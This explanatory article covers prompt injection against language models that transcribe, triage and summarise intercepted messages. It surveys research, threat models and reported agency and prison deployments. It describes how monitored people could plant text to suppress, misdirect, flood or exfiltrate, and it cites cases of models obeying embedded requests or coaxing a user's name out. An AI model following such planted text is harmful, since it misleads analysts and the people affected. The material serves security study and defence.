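# Prompt injection against language models that analyse surveillance and intelligence material

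## How a collected text can instruct the model that reads it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The attacker places text or sound in the model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. Anyone who uses a model to process other people's writing runs this risk. Intelligence agencies, police forces and prisons collect far more messages, calls and files than their staff can get through, and they now use language models to transcribe, translate, sort and summarise some of this material. The people under surveillance wrote or spoke much of it, and a few of them may guess that a language model will process it.

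A language model works on tokens, fragments of text about the size of a short word. It predicts the next token in a sequence, adds it to the sequence and repeats. To get a translation, a developer writes an instruction, attaches the foreign text and submits both as a single sequence. The developer can put labels around the foreign text, but the labels are tokens too. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", with no built-in distinction between data and instructions. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares this to a weakness in old telephone networks, where control signals shared a line with the voice. Callers could whistle commands at the switch until a new standard in the 1980s gave the signals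 their own channel.

In security, *untrusted content* means any part of the input that the operator did not write and cannot vouch for, which for an agency that intercepts messages is everything it collects.

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was instructed to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore that request and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

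In those examples the attacker typed the instruction into the system. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) tested instructions written by someone other than the user. They hid text from people viewing a web page, and Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, followed it when it read the page. They called this *indirect prompt injection*, meaning that someone with no access to the system plants an instruction in material the system will later read. People under surveillance have no login to the agency's software, so the indirect form is the one available to them.

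They also have an easier job than an attacker on the open web, who must hope that a victim's model fetches the right page. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) makes this point about security logs, the records of network traffic that companies search for intruders. Whatever an intruder sends ends up in the log, so delivery takes no extra effort, and the break-in and the instruction to overlook it can arrive in the same request. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) describes the same situation for seized phones and computers, where the suspect controlled the contents and the examiner has a duty to read them closely. Bulk interception differs from a seized phone in that most of the people whose messages it collects have nothing to hide and no idea that a model is reading them.

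*Hiring a Hackable Colleague*, a master's thesis by Lievisse Adriaanse (2024), was an early attempt to study attacks on AI in intelligence work. It follows the intelligence cycle, the textbook sequence of planning, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. Its three cases concern camouflage against drone cameras, corrupted training data, and an attack that wears analysts down by lowering their software's confidence in its outputs. None involves prompt injection, and the thesis relies on published literature, without access to any agency's systems. Its argument about how errors spread still applies to prompt injection. An error at one stage passes into the later ones, and because finished reports shape what an agency collects next, it can also affect the next cycle.

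### One message on its way to a report

In a hypothetical monitoring office, a model scores 10,000 messages a day. The staff can open 200 a day, so they open those with the highest scores. Twenty of the 10,000 messages matter, and ten of those come from one group whose members know that a model is reading, but not which model or what instructions it has.

The office turns collected material into reports through an *analysis pipeline* of transcription, translation, sorting, search, summary and drafting. Suppose a member of the group sends a voice message in a language that nobody on duty speaks.

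Speech recognition software turns the recording into text, and it is the first model to process the speaker's words, which it receives as audio. Software that only transcribes can get words wrong, but it can't follow instructions contained in them. Some newer systems are language models that accept audio and written instructions together, and these can treat a spoken sentence as an instruction.

The whole transcript then goes into a second input with an instruction to translate it. Goodside's examples attacked this step. Less noticeably, the model may also translate an embedded instruction correctly and so pass it on in the language in which the later models receive their instructions.

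The next step is *triage*, which sorts items by importance to decide which ones a person will see. The model receives the translated message and the office's criteria and returns a score. The group has the most to gain from an injection at this step, because no one opens a message that scores below the cutoff.

The message stays in the archive whatever its score. Weeks later an analyst may type in a question, and the search software puts it into one input with the passages that look relevant. The group's words are then in the same input as other people's, as also happens when a model summarises a batch. If triage handles one message at a time, planted text can alter only its own score, but in a summary of fifty messages it can alter what the analyst learns about the other forty-nine. Greshake and colleagues list false summaries of other senders' emails among the threats they foresee, and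 they expect people to be most exposed where summaries are hardest to check, as with large documents or a foreign language. Most of the office's intake is hard to check for these reasons.

In the last stage, a model drafts the report from summaries, notes and a few quotations, so the speaker's words may reach it only in paraphrase. Breitinger and colleagues still consider reporting the most important stage, because everyone ultimately relies on the report. In this office, a person sees the voice message only after triage, if at all, and then only in translation.

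### What an attacker may want

The obvious aim is to hide an item by getting the model to score it low or leave it out of a summary. The group might instead shift suspicion, so that the report names somebody else as the organiser. It might plant a false lead, such as a meeting that will never take place, which the office could spend a week investigating. Or it might flood the reviewers by getting the model to give harmless messages the top score, and 200 of these would fill the staff's day. Lievisse Adriaanse describes the equivalent for drone cameras, where decoys that the software mistakes for threats use up the hours that automation was supposed to save.

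A fifth aim is to extract data, such as the names of other people under surveillance or the questions analysts have been asking. Breitinger and colleagues add two aims from criminal investigations. A suspect may want to discredit the software, which could keep its findings out of court, or may want a tip-off, a signal sent from the examiner's machine that shows someone is looking. A tip-off could be more useful than hiding messages to a group that only suspects it is being watched.

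Which of these aims an attacker can achieve depends mostly on what the office allows its model to do. An *output attack* changes what the model reports, such as a label, a summary or a ranking, without making it use any tool. A tool is any function that the software lets the model call, such as running a search, writing a file or fetching a web page. An *action attack* makes a model use its tools, for example to send data out or change a record. The planted text can look much the same in both attacks. A model that can only read can only give a wrong answer, as Breitinger and colleagues put it, while one that can write files or reach the network can also act on the examiner's computer.

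Hiding, misdirecting, planting and flooding do not require the model to have tools. Pandey and Bhujang assume a model that cannot run commands, delete evidence or alter records, and they still find three results useful to an intruder: a harmless label on a hostile event, a summary that omits the attack, and advice to do nothing. Outside security, the best-known attacks on a model's output come from job applicants who hide text in their CVs. Kaspersky's researchers, writing on Securelist, find that these applicants ask for either a glowing summary or a higher ranking. A monitored group would want the opposite, an unremarkable summary and a lower ranking.

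Extraction and tip-offs normally require the model to act, so an office that cuts its model off from the internet removes most of that danger. Some risk remains because a person can act on the text the model produces. In one demonstration, Greshake and colleagues had a chatbot coax a user into giving their name and put it in a web link, which would send the name to the attacker if the user clicked. Cutting the connection also does not prevent errors in the scores and summaries that a monitoring office produces.

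### Code words, lies and poisoned training data

Code words, which people used long before computers, can defeat a model without being prompt injection. If a monitored group calls a weapon "the piano", the model may give the message a low score, but it is still following its instructions correctly. A human reader without the key would miss the meaning too.

A lie can be hard to tell apart from an injection. Breitinger and colleagues call a text a lie if the reader wrongly believes its claim, and an injection if the reader follows it as an instruction. Suppose a note on a seized laptop states that someone has already checked a certain folder and found nothing. An examiner takes that as a claim and can verify it, but a model may take it as an order to skip the folder. The same sentence can therefore be a lie to the examiner and an injection to the model, and nobody can tell from the wording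 alone which it will be. This makes defence harder, because software that scans for instructions will not find one in a plain false statement. False statements do not always work, though. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Thornton in which planted comments declaring that a piece of code had already passed an audit made no significant difference to the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models.

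Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data used to train a model, causing the model to make errors for everyone who uses it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, considers such attacks difficult to mount in the real world, because the attacker needs control over the training process. The cases it documents mostly involve systems that kept learning after release, like Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users corrupted within a day in 2016. Lievisse Adriaanse is more concerned, because much training data comes from public sources such as Wikipedia, and an attacker who knows when developers will copy a page can edit it just beforehand. Even so, the group in the example would have to corrupt the training data before the office got the model, whereas an injection requires only a message. An injection also leaves the model unchanged, so the model processes the next message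 normally. The exception is text planted in a shared archive, which can affect the model's output each time a search retrieves it. This is still an injection, because the model itself has not been altered.

### Measuring an attack on the office

Researchers report results as an *attack success rate*, the share of test attempts in which the model did what the injected instruction said. If all ten of the group's messages carry an injection and the model scores four of them low, the rate is 40%. But models also miss messages without any injection. If this one would have missed two of the four anyway, the injections caused only the other two misses, so a careful test runs the same messages with and without the planted text.

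If the injections work every time, and the model would otherwise have shown the staff all twenty important messages, the staff now see only ten. The missing ten are half of the messages the office exists to find, but they make up only 0.1% of the day's traffic, too few to noticeably change any overall measure of accuracy. Random checks would not help much. If the staff drew 100 messages at random from the 9,800 that the model had set aside, they would have about a one in ten chance of finding any of the missing ten.

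An *adaptive attacker* changes the injection after learning how the model or its defences respond, but the group never sees the scores, and its only feedback is whether the police come. It can practise on another model and hope for *transfer*, which is when an attack developed on one model succeeds against another. Breitinger and colleagues argue that commercial forensic products make this easier. Each product ships with the same built-in instructions for every customer, so a suspect who guesses which one the investigators use can study it without going near the investigation, as long as the version matches.

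One advantage the office has, or could have, is *provenance*, a record of where each piece of text came from and who could have written it. This is easy to keep for a single intercepted message, which comes with its sender, channel and time. It is harder later in the pipeline, because a summary that condenses fifty messages into three paragraphs loses the record unless the software tracks it for each sentence.

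## What documents and reporting show about systems in use

Prisons in the United States already run something close to the fictional monitoring office in the example. They record inmates' phone calls, the inmates know this, and several companies sell software that transcribes the recordings and searches the text for signs of crime.

### Calls and messages from prison

Most public information concerns Verus, made by the Texas company LEO Technologies. According to Biometric Update's *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior*, Verus takes in communications from a prison's telephone and messaging systems. Amazon Transcribe, a commercial speech recognition service, turns the calls into text, which "semantic, generative, and agentic AI" then analyses for context, coded language, relationships and possible threats. In the industry, "generative" describes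 models that write text, and "agentic" describes models that carry out several steps on their own, usually with tools. In a July press release for an add-on that recognises voices, LEO Technologies (2026) advertised a "proprietary LLM system", which could mean a large language model of its own or one adapted from another company.

According to its maker, Verus uses a language model to process inmates' words. A separate program transcribes the calls, so a caller who wanted to instruct the model would need an instruction that was still clear after transcription. An inmate who typed a message would not have that difficulty.

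In May 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons awarded LEO a five-year contract worth more than $106 million, according to Correctional News' *Federal Bureau of Prisons Selects Leo Technologies for 5-Year, $106 Million Contract* (2026). The Bureau had told industry in 2025 that it wanted software to transcribe, translate and analyse calls and electronic messages at its 120 institutions, with risk scores and maps of who is connected to whom. The published description of the award covers transcription, translation, search and analysis but does not mention scoring or generative AI, so outsiders cannot tell which parts of Verus the Bureau has switched on. LEO says Verus has processed 4.2 billion minutes of talk, or about 8,000 years, from more than 250 facilities. Even if the true figure is a tenth of that, prison staff could not have listened to more than a small fraction of it.

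In July the Bureau also hired Securus Technologies, a prison telephone company, to supply tablets with messaging to inmates at its 119 active facilities, according to Correctional News' *Federal Bureau of Prisons Awards Tablet Contract* (2026). The two contracts are separate, and the announcement does not connect the tablets to Verus. But the 2025 request covered electronic messages, and if Verus takes them in, federal inmates will be able to send text to a language model exactly as they typed it.

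Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*, relaying an MIT Technology Review story, reports that Securus trained one model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons and has piloted a broader one at places it refuses to name. Securus's president, Kevin Elder, says the software can also analyse video calls, texts and emails, and that it should detect crimes while people are still contemplating them. In February 2026 Securus announced OmniLens, a platform that puts calls, video and messages into one searchable store. BriefGlance's *Securus Unveils AI Prison Platform Amid Staffing Crises and Scrutiny* (2026) mostly restates the company's press release and does not say whether OmniLens includes the model trained on calls.

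The US military wants AI to monitor the phone calls of the more than 650 inmates at its prison complex at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon exploring AI to monitor military inmates’ phone calls* (2026) describes a request, with proposals due in August, for software that transcribes and translates calls, writes reports "with evidentiary or operational value" and includes agentic AI that makes decisions based on prompts. Officials also want the software to detect new slang that inmates invent for drugs or crimes.

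Verus's makers also advertise that it can interpret unfamiliar slang, which is useful to buyers because code words defeat a keyword search. A keyword search only compares words with a list, so it cannot follow instructions spoken in a phone call. Interpreting slang requires a model that processes whole passages as language, and prompt injection can work on that kind of model. A prison that moves from keyword search to such a model may therefore be more exposed to planted instructions.

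### Immigration enforcement

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used AI tools from the data company Palantir since spring 2025 to sort and summarise messages sent to its public tip line, according to a Department of Homeland Security document described in NDTV's *How ICE Agents Are Using AI-Powered Tools To Track Protesters, Suspects*. The article does not name the type of model, though language models are normally used to summarise free text. The messages are sent to ICE rather than intercepted, but anyone can send one, including a person under investigation who wants ICE to look at someone else.

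ICE has bigger plans for material it collects itself. Biometric Update's *ICE seeks AI platform to analyze billions of investigative records* describes a system that ICE asked companies about in August 2026. It would hold live wiretaps, emails, financial records and data copied from seized phones, and agents could question all of it in ordinary English through a generative assistant. ICE called it a criminal investigative platform and said it was not a mass-surveillance tool. Wriston and Barragán (2026) report in *Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search* that by October the government intended to give the work to the Nebraska company Pen-Link without competition. The assistant would also summarise, map, translate and transcribe. ICE would log every use, which would help investigators reconstruct an attack afterwards but would not stop it.

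Wriston and Barragán also found a separate ICE project in the department's public inventory of AI tools. It would use a large language model to search and summarise translated wiretap recordings, and the inventory lists it as not yet deployed. The entry is the clearest official statement that an American agency plans to use a language model on intercepted conversations.

A third plan covers detention centres. In autumn 2026 ICE published a request for information with a 73-page specification for a software suite that would analyse detainees' communications and live video. La Nación's *El ICE busca tecnología para analizar videos y reconocer voces* lists phone calls, messages, tablet communications and video visits among the suite's inputs, with automatic translation into English. According to Biometric Update's *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers*, the software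 would interpret context, detect coded language, write summaries and possibly draft investigative or intelligence reports. It would also analyse the people detainees talk to, so the untrusted content would include the words of relatives and friends outside.

In those drafts, ICE wants each material statement linked to its source, which would let an investigator trace a false sentence back to the call it came from. The links would not help the investigator find a call that the draft left out.

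ICE is still doing market research on the suite. Manríquez (2026) reports in *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* that the agency posted 133 answers to vendors' questions on 27 October and moved the deadline to 29 October. It has not announced a contractor or a start date.

### The CIA and the NSA

Evidence about AI in American foreign intelligence comes mostly from speeches. On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and that it had had more than 300 AI projects the year before. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports these claims. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further and says that no human was involved. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*,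 relaying Politico, calls the report fully autonomous. None of the three articles gives the report's subject or source material. The model could have condensed foreign newspapers or an informant's messages, and the risk of injection would be very different in the two cases.

Ellis said the "AI co-workers" that the CIA plans to build into its analysts' software would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards, assist with triage and point out trends for analysts to examine. Semafor reports a two-year timeline for adding them to all the agency's analytic platforms. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The 300 projects already cover data processing and translation, according to The Decoder.

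The CIA gathers much of its intelligence from human sources, so its models will often process an officer's account of a meeting rather than the informant's own words. Documents and recordings that an informant hands over are riskier, because the people under observation may have produced them.

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, which puts it closer to the imagined monitoring office. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster". Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience that the agency wants access to all models, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*. Ellis likewise said that the CIA wants several suppliers. Prompt injections are harder to practise against an agency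 that switches between models and does not disclose which ones it uses.

*How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum ordering the intelligence agencies to buy AI faster. It also describes an NSA reorganisation, due to be complete in January 2027, that includes a centre devoted to AI. Plans slip, and officials giving speeches have reasons to make their agencies sound modern, but the agencies are under orders to move quickly.

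### Unit 8200

More is public about the language models of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, than about those of the CIA or the NSA, because insiders have talked about the unit. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, describes two kinds of model.

The smaller models were already classifying Palestinians' conversations, transcribing spoken Arabic and translating it into Hebrew, and making the material searchable. Two sources said that the army used them to identify people who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Commanders could also read translated intercepts and choose suspects for arrest without knowing Arabic or going through the unit's language centres. That removes the person best placed to notice an odd sentence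 in the original. Most of this comes from anonymous sources. The army did not answer specific questions and said only that professionals lead a rigorous process to ensure accuracy.

The larger model was meant to answer officers' questions about particular people. Three security sources confirmed that it existed, and one said its training text comprised 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted conversations. An officer who presented himself as the project's lead had also described it in a public lecture. Training continued in the second half of 2024. The investigation did not establish whether the army had deployed the model, and its present state is unclear. Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* describes a chatbot built on an Arabic language model, which analysed reactions in Arabic-speaking countries after Israel killed the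 Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah in September 2024. The chatbot may be an early version of the same model. If so, part of the project was in use while training continued.

Both Unit 8200 and Securus trained models on the conversations of the people they watch, which makes data poisoning somewhat less impractical for those people. However, they would have had to know about the project while their conversations were being recorded, and according to the +972 report, Unit 8200's project drew almost no public notice before 2025.

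Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees on the Israeli project during their reserve duty, told the investigation that a security agency has to run AI on an internal system isolated from other networks. This isolation would also make it harder for an injection to send data out. But the Israeli army also bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, +972 Magazine reports. Microsoft later cancelled the unit's access to some cloud storage and AI services after reports that the unit was storing intercepted calls there, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology*.

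### Britain

No public document describes a particular British intelligence system of this kind in any detail. In 2024 the then heads of the CIA and MI6 said jointly that their agencies used AI for tasks that included summarisation and finding key information "in a sea of data". *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 by the London campaign group Privacy International, quotes that statement, adds clues from leaks, procurement requests and policy papers, and concludes that agencies can probably analyse sentiment, map relationships and identify targets. The group's companion report of the same title adds translation and profiling to the list. It acknowledges that it relied partly on assumptions drawn from other countries and from what the tools can do, so its list of uses is only a reasonable inference.

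Its legal findings are firmer because they rest on published law. British intelligence agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. Privacy International argues that the Investigatory Powers Act, which governs interception, also leaves serious gaps around AI. Outsiders therefore have few legal ways to find out whether or how the agencies test their software.

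### Who checks the output, and who tests the software

Nearly every agency and company promises that people stay in charge. The promises differ a good deal in what they cover.

| System | Stage | Human check described | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verus | In use in prisons | Qualified staff review findings before acting | LEO Technologies |
| Securus call model | Pilot | Staff decide whether to act on a flag | Prison Phone Justice |
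| Fort Leavenworth monitoring | Proposals due August 2026 | None described | DefenseScoop |
| ICE tip line | In use | None described | NDTV |
| ICE wiretap assistant | Planned | Logging only | Wriston and Barragán |
| ICE detention suite | Market research | Staff review reports and consequential findings; no penalty on AI findings alone | Biometric Update |
| CIA co-workers | Planned | Humans make the important decisions | The Decoder |
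| NSA models | Some in use | A person checks output for compliance with the law | ExecutiveGov |
| Unit 8200 targeting | In use | At least two people before a strike | Ben Kimon |

In *הטכנולוגיה שבמוקד סערת נז"א, והטענה המופרכת בסרט* (Ben Kimon, 2026), a Hebrew article on the news site Ynet, Israeli security officials acknowledged using algorithms to incriminate people and said that an intelligence officer and then an operations commander approve each target. Sources in earlier +972 investigations had called human approval in another targeting program, Lavender, a "rubber stamp". Kosiba said that a human must "double-, triple-check" what the NSA's models produce, but the purpose was to keep the agency within the law, which does not guarantee that a summary is accurate.

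Most of these checks begin when the software shows a person an alert, a suspect or a draft. They give some protection against an injection that frames an innocent caller, because somebody should look at the evidence before acting, but almost none against one that hides a call, which may never reach a reviewer.

Biometric Update's account of the requirements ICE proposes for its detention suite also mentions no test in which a detainee deliberately tries to mislead the model. The acceptance test starts from a communication that the system has already flagged, and requires the software to produce the recording, transcript, translation, possible speakers and related records. Vendors must separately measure false and missed voice matches, alert accuracy, and performance under different recording conditions, with pass marks to be set later. A vendor could meet every listed measure using only recordings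 of people who were not trying to mislead the system.

Little public information is available about safeguards elsewhere in ICE. The agency runs a platform for language models called STELLA, with 12 applications in use and "AI guardrails" among its features, according to Biometric Update's *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands*. Guardrails usually filter a model's inputs and outputs, and some guardrail products check for prompt injection. The procurement papers do not show whether STELLA's guardrails do this, or whether STELLA is connected to ICE's surveillance databases.

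ICE seems to be at an early stage in giving its models tools, which limits the scope for action attacks. Its chief information officer said in May 2026 that the agency was not using AI agents and had no plans to. FedScoop's *ICE IT shop looks to build ‘agentic software factory’* reports that a few months later the agency was asking companies for agents that write and test software, on condition that none of them "silently expand its own permissions". In the detention suite, autonomous multi-step analysis is optional and would need separate authorisation. Verus and the Fort Leavenworth request already include agentic AI, but neither LEO nor the military has published a list of what the agents may do, which could range from running another search to sending an alert.

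None of the coverage of these systems mentions a prompt injection test. Agencies would have good reason to classify the results, and a company whose system did badly would be unlikely to publish them. Some agencies and companies may have tested thoroughly, but outsiders can't distinguish them from those that never tested.

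## The argument from how language models work

In December 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published David C's warning about prompt injection. GCHQ withholds most of its staff's surnames, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*. David C's warning is written for people who build software and does not mention intercepted messages, but its argument applies to any language model, including one that an interception agency uses.

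### The comparison with databases

David C thinks it is dangerous to assume, as many security specialists do, that engineers can fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose a prison's website lets visitors look up an inmate by surname. A carelessly written program builds its command by joining the request to find a record with whatever the visitor typed. With the right punctuation, a visitor can end the surname early, and the database then runs the rest of what they typed as a command, perhaps one that returns every record.

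A *parameterised query* prevents this. The program first sends the command with a blank where the surname goes, and the database determines which operation to perform. The program then sends the typed text to fill the blank. Because the operation is already fixed, the database can only compare the text with the surnames on file. A typed command matches nobody, so the visitor gets an empty result.

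A language model has no blank of this kind. The operator's instruction and the collected message form one sequence, and the model uses all of it to predict the next token. Developers can scan messages for injections, mark them as data, or train the model to prioritise the operator's instructions, but David C regards each method as an attempt to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. David C concludes that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

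David C prefers to compare the model to a *confused deputy*, a program that has more authority than the person using it and misuses that authority on the person's behalf. For example, suppose a printing service can write to any folder in an office. A clerk who has no access to the payroll folder asks the service to save a printout over a file there. The service has permission, so it overwrites the file. Programmers can fix this by making the service check the clerk's own permissions before it carries out each request.

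The repair does not carry over to language models, because the model may misidentify whose request it is carrying out. In the hypothetical monitoring office, the triage model has the power to decide what the staff see, and an injection lets the sender of a voice message use that power without any right to it. David C advises limiting what a hijacked model could do, and reconsidering the use of a model where the remaining risk is intolerable. Such limits do little against output attacks, because a model bought to score messages has to be able to score them.

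### The attack as a formula

To test attacks, researchers needed a more exact definition. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, defined a prompt injection as a change to the data of one task that makes the software carry out a different task, which the attacker chose. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SecInfer*, wrote the attacker's goal in symbols:

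`f(s_t || x_c) ~ r_e`

The two bars mean that one text directly follows the other in a single input. The wavy line means that two responses have the same meaning, whatever their wording.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the monitoring office |
|---|---|---|
| `f` | The language model | The triage model |
| `s_t` | The operator's instruction | The request for a score, with the criteria |
| `x_t` | The data without any injection | The message as the sender would otherwise have written it |
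| `x_c` | The contaminated data | The message with planted text in it |
| `r_t` | A response that does the operator's task | A high score, if the message matters |
| `r_e` | The response the attacker wants | A low score |

Without an attack, `f(s_t || x_t) ~ r_t`, where `f` is the model, `s_t` the instruction, `x_t` the data and `r_t` the expected response. The attacker changes only the data, leaving the model and the instruction as the office set them. The NCSC's objection applies to the step marked `||`, which joins the instruction and the data into one text, because a parameterised query never joins them.

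When GPT-3 printed a taunt instead of a translation, the failure was obvious. A check on the form of the output would not catch an injection that made a triage model return a low score, because low scores are normal answers.

Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same planted text can work on one run and fail on the next. In their survey of the field, *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) therefore define the attacker's aim as finding the text most likely to produce the wanted response. They estimate that there are around 10^250 possible 50-token texts, too many to test them all in advance.

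### When the instruction is the evidence

Intercepted messages are full of commands, whereas nobody has a good reason to type one into a surname box. People tell each other to bring the car round, delete the photos, send money to a cousin and say nothing to somebody's brother. The office may collect the messages because of such sentences, so a filter that deleted everything resembling an instruction would delete the evidence.

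A model can also mistake an ordinary request for an instruction when nobody is attacking it. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) simulated an email assistant with Microsoft's Phi-3. They told it to summarise some emails and never to act on requests inside them. In one email, Daniel, who was planning a team event, asked a colleague to send back a confirmation, and the assistant sent it. An intelligence office that let its model send emails could reply to a suspect by accident in the same way.

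The analyst needs a model that reports embedded instructions without following them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the general goal as a model that can draw information from untrusted text without letting the text change its goals or permissions. Training a model to disregard embedded instructions may not achieve this. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, found that one model trained to resist injections also reported far fewer of them. An analyst would want those reports, because an instruction written for a machine suggests that the sender expects a machine to process the message.

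Triage raises a further difficulty because a message's content is supposed to affect its score. If someone writes that Friday's meeting is off, the score should probably fall, provided the meeting really is off. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The right response depends on whether that is true, which separating instructions from data does not settle.

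They also prove that a model must respond with the same probabilities to identical inputs, whether a claim in them is true or invented by an attacker. The more readily it acts on the claim when it is true, the more readily it acts on it when it is a lie. The proof does not show that true and false claims always produce identical inputs, since that depends on what the system can verify. An intelligence agency can verify more than an email assistant can, perhaps by comparing a message with other calls or a phone's location, but a triage model that receives only the message cannot make those comparisons.

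### What the argument proves

The NCSC's argument shows that nobody can guarantee, from the way a model is built, that planted text will never work, but it doesn't show how often such text will succeed. People also take in instructions and information through the same senses, yet they rarely obey orders they read in somebody else's letter.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) stated a similar argument as a theorem in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. The word "send" gets the same numbers whether the operator or a suspect wrote it. Across three models' vocabularies, 62% to 82% of the tokens in operators' instructions also occurred in ordinary users' messages.

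If the two kinds of text overlap inside the model, even the best method of using these numbers to tell them apart must sometimes fail. When both kinds are equally common, its error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the *total variation distance*, is 0 when the two kinds look identical and 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.5, the best method is wrong a quarter of the time. The overlap is obvious for single tokens. Pant and colleagues assume some overlap in the richer representations that a model builds from context, and their measurements of one Llama model are consistent with that.

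The theorem also depends on how models are used and trained. Untrusted text has to influence the model's output, because a model that ignored a message could not summarise it. Training can cover only a finite number of the endless ways people can express the same thing. Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence inside such a model can guarantee that an irrelevant change of wording will never alter a decision, such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool.

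One step of the paper's proof treats the lack of a guarantee as an actual failure. Training a model on some phrasings cannot guarantee how it will respond to others, but the model may still respond correctly. The paper's own small experiment tried five known injection techniques on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Both refused every time, although several attacks changed the length or framing of the answers. These results show that a model without a boundary can resist some attacks, but five techniques are far too few to call either model safe.

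Filters have a similar limit. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a filter in front of a model cannot remove every injection if it leaves safe inputs unchanged and treats similar inputs similarly. The proof does not cover filters that can reject inputs, so the monitoring office could use one and send doubtful messages to a person, within the limit of 200 review places a day. According to Damianakis and Psounis, researchers now broadly agree that prompt injection can be contained but not solved.

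Chat software labels each stretch of text with a role, such as the user's words or the output of a tool, but there is evidence that models can rely more on the text's style than on its label to identify that role. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers to detect these roles in the internal states of four models. They used identical web text under different labels, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When they then put users' messages under the tool label, the classifiers still rated the text 76% to 88% likely to be a user's.

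That result is a concern for analysing intercepted messages, because people in them ask each other to do things, much as users ask chatbots. But Ye and colleagues worked with chatbot conversations, and a transcript of two cousins arguing about a car may sound less like a user's request.

### Teaching a model to rank its sources

The main reply to the NCSC is that training can teach a model a distinction that its design lacks. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks instructions by source. The current version ranks the system message first, followed by the developer, the user and the output of tools. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between these ranks. An attacking model repeatedly wrote low-ranked messages to make GPT-5-Mini break a high-ranked rule, and a short program checked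 whether it had obeyed the rule. Paid human attackers, who could revise their attempts, succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it.

That is a large improvement, but it leaves the kind of residual risk that David C predicted. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that describing the hierarchy in a model's instructions has little effect, so an office could not get the same benefit that way.

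Even a model that obeyed the ranking perfectly would not separate instructions from data. Under the rule that Guo and colleagues use, a model follows a lower-ranked instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. For example, a collected message might ask that any summary describe its sender as a schoolteacher. This request does not conflict with an instruction to summarise the message, so a model could comply without breaking the hierarchy.

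Collected text should have no authority. Damianakis and Psounis, who compared the documents of several AI companies, put uploaded files, retrieved documents and text quoted inside a user's message in a tier with no authority. The model still needs some sign of where the quoted text begins, because if an office's software pastes a transcript into the same message as the analyst's question, both arrive labelled as the user's.

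### Building in a boundary

Zverev and colleagues, who ran the test with Daniel's email, also devised a measure of how well a model keeps instructions and data apart. They assembled 9,160 tasks, each with an unrelated question attached. In one, the model has to judge whether a paragraph about a product launch is positive or negative, and the extra question asks for the name of a group of crows. The model should answer the question if it is among the instructions. If it is inside the paragraph, the model should treat it as part of the text to be judged, and the word "murder" should not appear in the response. The *separation score* is calculated from the questions that a model answered as instructions, and is the share of them that it did not answer as data.

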